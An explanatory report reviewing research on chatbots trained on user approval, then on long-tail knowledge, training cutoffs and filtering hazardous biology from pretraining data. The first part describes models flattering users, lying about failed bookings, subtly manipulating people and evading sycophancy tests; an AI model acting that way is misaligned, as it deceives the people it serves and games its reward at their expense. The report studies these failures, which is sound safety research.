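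A test on real users produced milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live chat service whose users could leave a "love" reaction on a message. Developers trained two versions of the model to earn these reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and randomly assigned users to one of them or to the original. The more weight the developers gave to the reactions, the more of them the model received. Most visibly, its answers became more positive and bubbly. The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people often leave a "love" reaction when they say goodbye.

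### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how that affects the user. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

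They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the endorsed participants' ratings differed from those of the criticised participants.

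| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, for people's own conflicts, which are the most realistic case. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

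The experiments measured what people intended just after a conversation and did not check whether they later made up with the other person. Because one group received endorsement and the other received disapproval, part of the difference between them may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared flattery with neutral answers and followed people for longer. They gave GPT-4o different instructions so that one version supported the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user. In the longest study, 1,364 American adults were randomly assigned to one of these chatbots or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from situations in which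 a person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

After each conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. Training on thumbs-up ratings would reward these reactions. But over the three weeks, the flattered group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

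This is the best evidence so far that flattery can win approval immediately and do harm that appears only later, but it is modest. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had planned it in advance. Flattery had no detectable effect on two of the main measures, how well people felt understood by others and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The groups also did not differ in emotional well-being or time spent with other people.

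In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical answers. But the two teams asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

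Real ratings show a similar conflict between approval and benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

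Some of these users came to harm. A few adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others later regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Usually, though, the researchers could see only the conversation, not what the user did next. People who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, rather than a passing preference that people would later regret.

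### When approval is a good guide

Ratings still contain a lot of useful information. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and sees it crash knows the answer was bad before rating it. Approval is a much poorer guide when the user cannot see the mistake, as with the failed booking, or when the harm comes later, as with the tablets.

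Comfort can also be a benefit in itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% were positive about it, slightly more than the 9.5% that expressed serious concern. Some users compared it to a technique therapists use. These users may be right that it helped them, though the man with the tablets would probably have said the same.

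In the worked example, moving from (1, 9) to (5, 5) raises the true value from 4.00 to 4.47, even though the score counts only agreeableness. A chatbot that gives correct advice so rudely that nobody follows it would help people more if it were nicer. But the score keeps rising past (5, 5), where the true value is highest, so developers need another measurement to know when to stop.

### Adding more measures

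The obvious repair is to measure accuracy and add it to the score. Even an imperfect measure would help. If the score in the example were √a + 0.5√b, which gives accuracy half the weight it deserves, the highest-scoring split would be (8, 2), with a true value of 4.24, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. With a quarter of the proper weight, the true value would be 3.83. Giving accuracy too little weight resembles OpenAI's explanation of its update, in which the new signals reduced the old safeguard's influence without removing it.

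Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the score as the system changes. In the example, developers would reward agreeableness until it reached five units and then reward accuracy. They prove that such updates can keep improving the true value if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for people to respond. They also suggest forbidding the system from changing anything the score ignores. Both remedies require developers to know what the score leaves out. A developer can test whether a chatbot agrees with false statements, but cannot easily find out whether its users still take their tablets.

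A new measure also has to cover the conversations in which the harm occurs. Public sycophancy tests failed to detect the chatbots that Williams and colleagues had trained, because the tests did not include the situations in which the chatbots had learned to misbehave. The researchers also used language models to judge conversations like those in the training. These models recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler manipulation. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests are therefore clearly better than none, but a good result on them would not rule out flattery of a small group of users.

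### Following users for longer

Developers could also wait before they judge an answer. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that waiting is practical, at least for comparing whole models. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so OpenAI could have run a three-week trial before each update.

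Training a chatbot on the results of long trials is much harder than training it on thumbs-up ratings. Reinforcement learning needs a score for particular answers, which a thumbs-up provides immediately. If someone is less satisfied with their friends after 12 conversations, nobody can tell which of the chatbot's answers was responsible. Long trials are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to training it.

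What developers measure at the end also matters. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but people can stay satisfied with a flattering chatbot for a long time. In the three-week study, participants felt more understood by it over time, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as close friends and family. If Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only about the chatbot, these results would have looked like a success. They found the possible downside because they also asked participants about the rest of their lives.

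Training over longer stretches of conversation could make manipulation worse, because the chatbot would have more time to influence the person who rates it. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and did not find much more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the question remains open.

### Choices, warnings and written principles

Another suggestion is to let users choose their chatbot's personality. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would offer several default ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering a choice respects people's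 preferences, but it probably won't reduce flattery much.

Warning users about sycophancy may help more. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. In the model, users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of falsehoods much less often than users who didn't know. Some were still misled, because they had to judge how sycophantic the chatbot was from the same answers that were misleading them. Real people reason less carefully, and nobody has shown that a warning would work as well on them.

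Developers can also write principles for how a chatbot should behave and train it to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document of this kind, already discouraged sycophancy before the April update. It did not prevent the update's release, because none of the required tests checked for sycophancy.

Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, even those the user had approved of. In one version, the model judged conversations against a list of principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the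 training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests.

These results come from a small model from 2024, and the filter removed bad examples without showing the chatbot better ones. Developers now often train on artificial examples written to illustrate their principles, which may work better. But more recently, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or decisions. Written principles are therefore most useful if developers also test for violations and are willing to delay a popular update when they find them.

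## Rare facts, and facts removed on purpose

A language model usually fails to learn a fact that appears only once in its training data. Occasionally, a model can infer a fact that is not stated in any of its training documents. A list of the documents missing from a dataset is therefore only a rough guide to which facts a model will lack.

### How many documents a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. The program they used, which recognises the names of people, places and things, took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, including C4 and the Pile.

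A document can name Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers checked 300 of the counted documents, each for a different question. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a count of ten includes only about three documents that give the answer.

The researchers then tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and public training data, on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. Size also mattered, as the model was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

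Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also tested the effect of the documents themselves. They took 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document from C4, which removed about 30% of the collection. They then trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full collection and another on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, because even the first had hardly learned those facts. The second model also had 30% less training, but that alone would not explain why it fell behind mainly on the well-documented questions.

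Deleting the only three documents about a village may make no measurable difference to a model of this size, because the model would not have learned from them anyway. Larger models can learn more from rare text, as the small gains from obscure books in Books3 suggest.

Combining collections would not help much, because facts that are rare in one tend to be rare in the others. Rank correlations between the five collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Accuracy on rare facts improves only slowly as models get larger. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need a quintillion parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion instead. Neither number is a good forecast for today's models, which have much more training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language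 Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later research and concludes that models still fail on rare facts even though their average performance has improved.

### Whether models admit that they do not know

A model that lacks a fact can say so or invent an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a test that distinguishes the two, with questions from professional and academic fields that models must answer without searching. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer costs nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering changes its expected score by

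p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a guess can never lower the score, so a model trained or chosen for accuracy alone has no reason to decline.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Scores have since improved a lot. In spring 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had an index of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% wrongly and declined 6%. In results published after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, the company gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which implies 24% wrong and 9% declined. The best models now give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than they did a few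 months earlier, but when they don't answer correctly, they still usually give a wrong answer instead of declining. The company has revised the test since its launch, so small differences between scores from different dates may not mean much.

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. In the later results, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate of invented answers, at 1%. *Know2Guess* (2026) shows the same trade-off among small open-weight models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B did better than either, declining 92% of the questions it should have and 6% of those it should have answered, so developers can reduce invention without making a model refuse everything.

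Missing documents do not explain all of these failures. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions that were difficult for several open models, although Wikipedia answers all of them. Most large training collections include Wikipedia, so a model that gets one of these questions wrong was probably trained on the answer and failed to retain it.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

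A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers collected no more training data. Without a search tool, a model has no information about later events. Developers usually announce a single date, but a model's information on a subject may be years older than that.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and tested how well various models predicted the text of each version. They call the month a model predicts best that model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting the versions from mid-2019.

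The main reason is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Other sites copy Wikipedia articles and don't update them, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Developers' programs for removing duplicates miss copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another collection, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contains Wikipedia text from other sites.

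Suppose ten documents name a town's former mayor and one names her successor, in otherwise identical sentences. A model that minimises its average error will give the former mayor a probability of 10/11, even though its training data included the newest document. Developers can counter this by repeating the newest version. The Pile included three copies of a March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and models trained on the Pile were best at predicting articles from that month. After developers removed the repeated copies, a model trained on the remaining data had an earlier effective cutoff.

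Predicting an article's wording and answering questions about it are different tasks. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the average score fell abruptly. The table shows the results for four models from 2025.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Score falls in | Average score before and after each fall | Declined after the last fall |
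|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | not compared | December 2024 | 1.61 before | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32% |

Grok-4, the highest-scoring model in the test, did well on events until late 2024, which matches the cutoff given by its developer, xAI. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 did worse on events after February 2023, more than a year before their stated cutoffs. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so a model's training data contain few documents about events shortly before the cutoff. Declined questions may also explain part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period, and a model gets no credit for declining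 a question even if it could have answered correctly.

GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem and declined only a third of the questions about events after September 2023. Its average score of 0.19 means that it answered at least about half of all those questions wrong. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much either, since Grok-4 gave a date a year too early and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

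### Filtering out hazardous biology

Developers sometimes want a model not to know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data would produce a model that lacks this knowledge but is otherwise normal.

Their filter had two stages. A program first looked for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a classifier judged whether it was hazardous. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

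The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They measured hazardous knowledge with a public four-choice test of harmless, related facts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model could not compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

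Filtering also withstood deliberate tampering more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after training, which tend to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. But the protection is not permanent, and O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, warns companies against treating filtering as a complete solution.

Filtered models lack hazardous facts that were removed from their training data, but they can still use those facts when someone supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. This limits the protection, although a person who already has the document may gain little from the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also benefit from this ability by giving only trusted researchers access to a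 database of sensitive papers.

Filtering by subject works better than filtering by website because it can also catch copies on other sites. As an invented example, suppose a filter removes 99% of the documents that contain a fact. If 50 documents contain it, an average of half a document will remain, and the model will almost certainly not learn it. If 10,000 documents contain it, 100 will remain, which may be enough. Filtering should therefore work better for specialised facts than for common ones.

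O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing offensive text has had less reliable effects because a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents.

The experiment has important limits because the models were small and the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it got half the questions on the original test right. Knowing facts is also only part of being able to cause harm. Anthropic's study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect in the same direction. Using a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance. An unofficial summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% before and 30.8% after. If guessing scores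 25%, the model knew little even before filtering, since it scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

OpenAI says it also filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, particularly to remove hazardous biological knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about how they filter data.

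### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents loses harmless text and may still miss short hazardous passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give an example of how much a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from training on English documents, a few of which contained a French phrase or sentence.

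Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In a news story about the war in Syria, for example, their classifier might mark a sentence about a skin disease and leave the rest. They then either stopped the model from learning to predict the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank.

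The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. With the blanks, such a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They knew slightly less about biology, and their knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

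The filtered models answered health questions even when they lacked the knowledge to do so. One wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for refusing a whole subject, but the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions about only one.

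Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment. Medicine may also be easier to separate from other subjects than some dangerous knowledge is. Anthropic, writing about a related method called GRAM, warns that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### Working out a fact from scattered hints

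Even a perfect filter removes only the documents that state or discuss a fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that no training document states. They further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of examples, each giving one distance or direction between a known city and a place called "City 50337", such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney. Together, the examples were enough to identify the place as Paris. The researchers did the same for four other cities.

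When asked afterwards to name the cities, the models were right 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer an average probability of 57%. The questions didn't include the distances, so the models must have combined the examples during training.

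The other four tasks were more abstract:

- Models that saw only the results of coin flips had to judge how biased each coin was. The researchers could tell from the models' answers whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to do this with 90% confidence.
- Models that saw only inputs and outputs had to write down the function connecting them. They usually managed this for simple functions such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.
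- When two unnamed functions produced the outputs, the models did better than guessing at identifying them, but still poorly.
- In the last task, models saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%.

The models did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared them on, so newer models may do better still, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than size.

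These results do not show that a chatbot could reconstruct biology that was filtered out of its training data. The researchers gave the models thousands of examples designed to reveal one answer, while the hints in ordinary training data are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. A broad filter also removes many of the hints. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models evidently could not work out the test answers from what remained, though a larger model might.

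The hints also have to determine the answer. If a model has only a place's exact distances from two cities, the place could usually be at either of two points on the globe, and reasoning can't show which is right. A third distance usually identifies the right one.

### What retrieval can and cannot repair

The simplest remedy for a rare fact that someone has written down is retrieval, which needs only one good document instead of hundreds. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. In a more realistic test, a simple search program chose three paragraphs by matching words. The models still did better, no matter how many training documents covered the fact, although the program was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

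But a search tool helps only if the chatbot uses it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge seems to end in October 2023, about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the limit the European Union set in February 2024. The model answered from older and less protective American standards and gave no hint that its information might be out of date. An American employer might have wanted those standards, but a European employer who followed them could have left workers at risk. Nothing in the question indicated that the rules had recently changed, so a chatbot with a search tool might not have used it.

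Claude Fable 5.1's test results suggest how large this problem could be. If a chatbot with the same scores searched only when it would otherwise have declined to answer, it would look up 9% of the questions and answer another 24% incorrectly without searching. Developers can avoid this by making a chatbot search before every factual answer, but that takes more time and money. The test did not allow searching, so it does not show how often chatbots search in practice.

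A search can also return an outdated page, because the web has many of the same old copies that make training data out of date. And it cannot return information that nobody recorded. A doctor who searched for information about an asthmatic with pneumonia would find articles warning that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but not how many such patients would have died if they had stayed at home.
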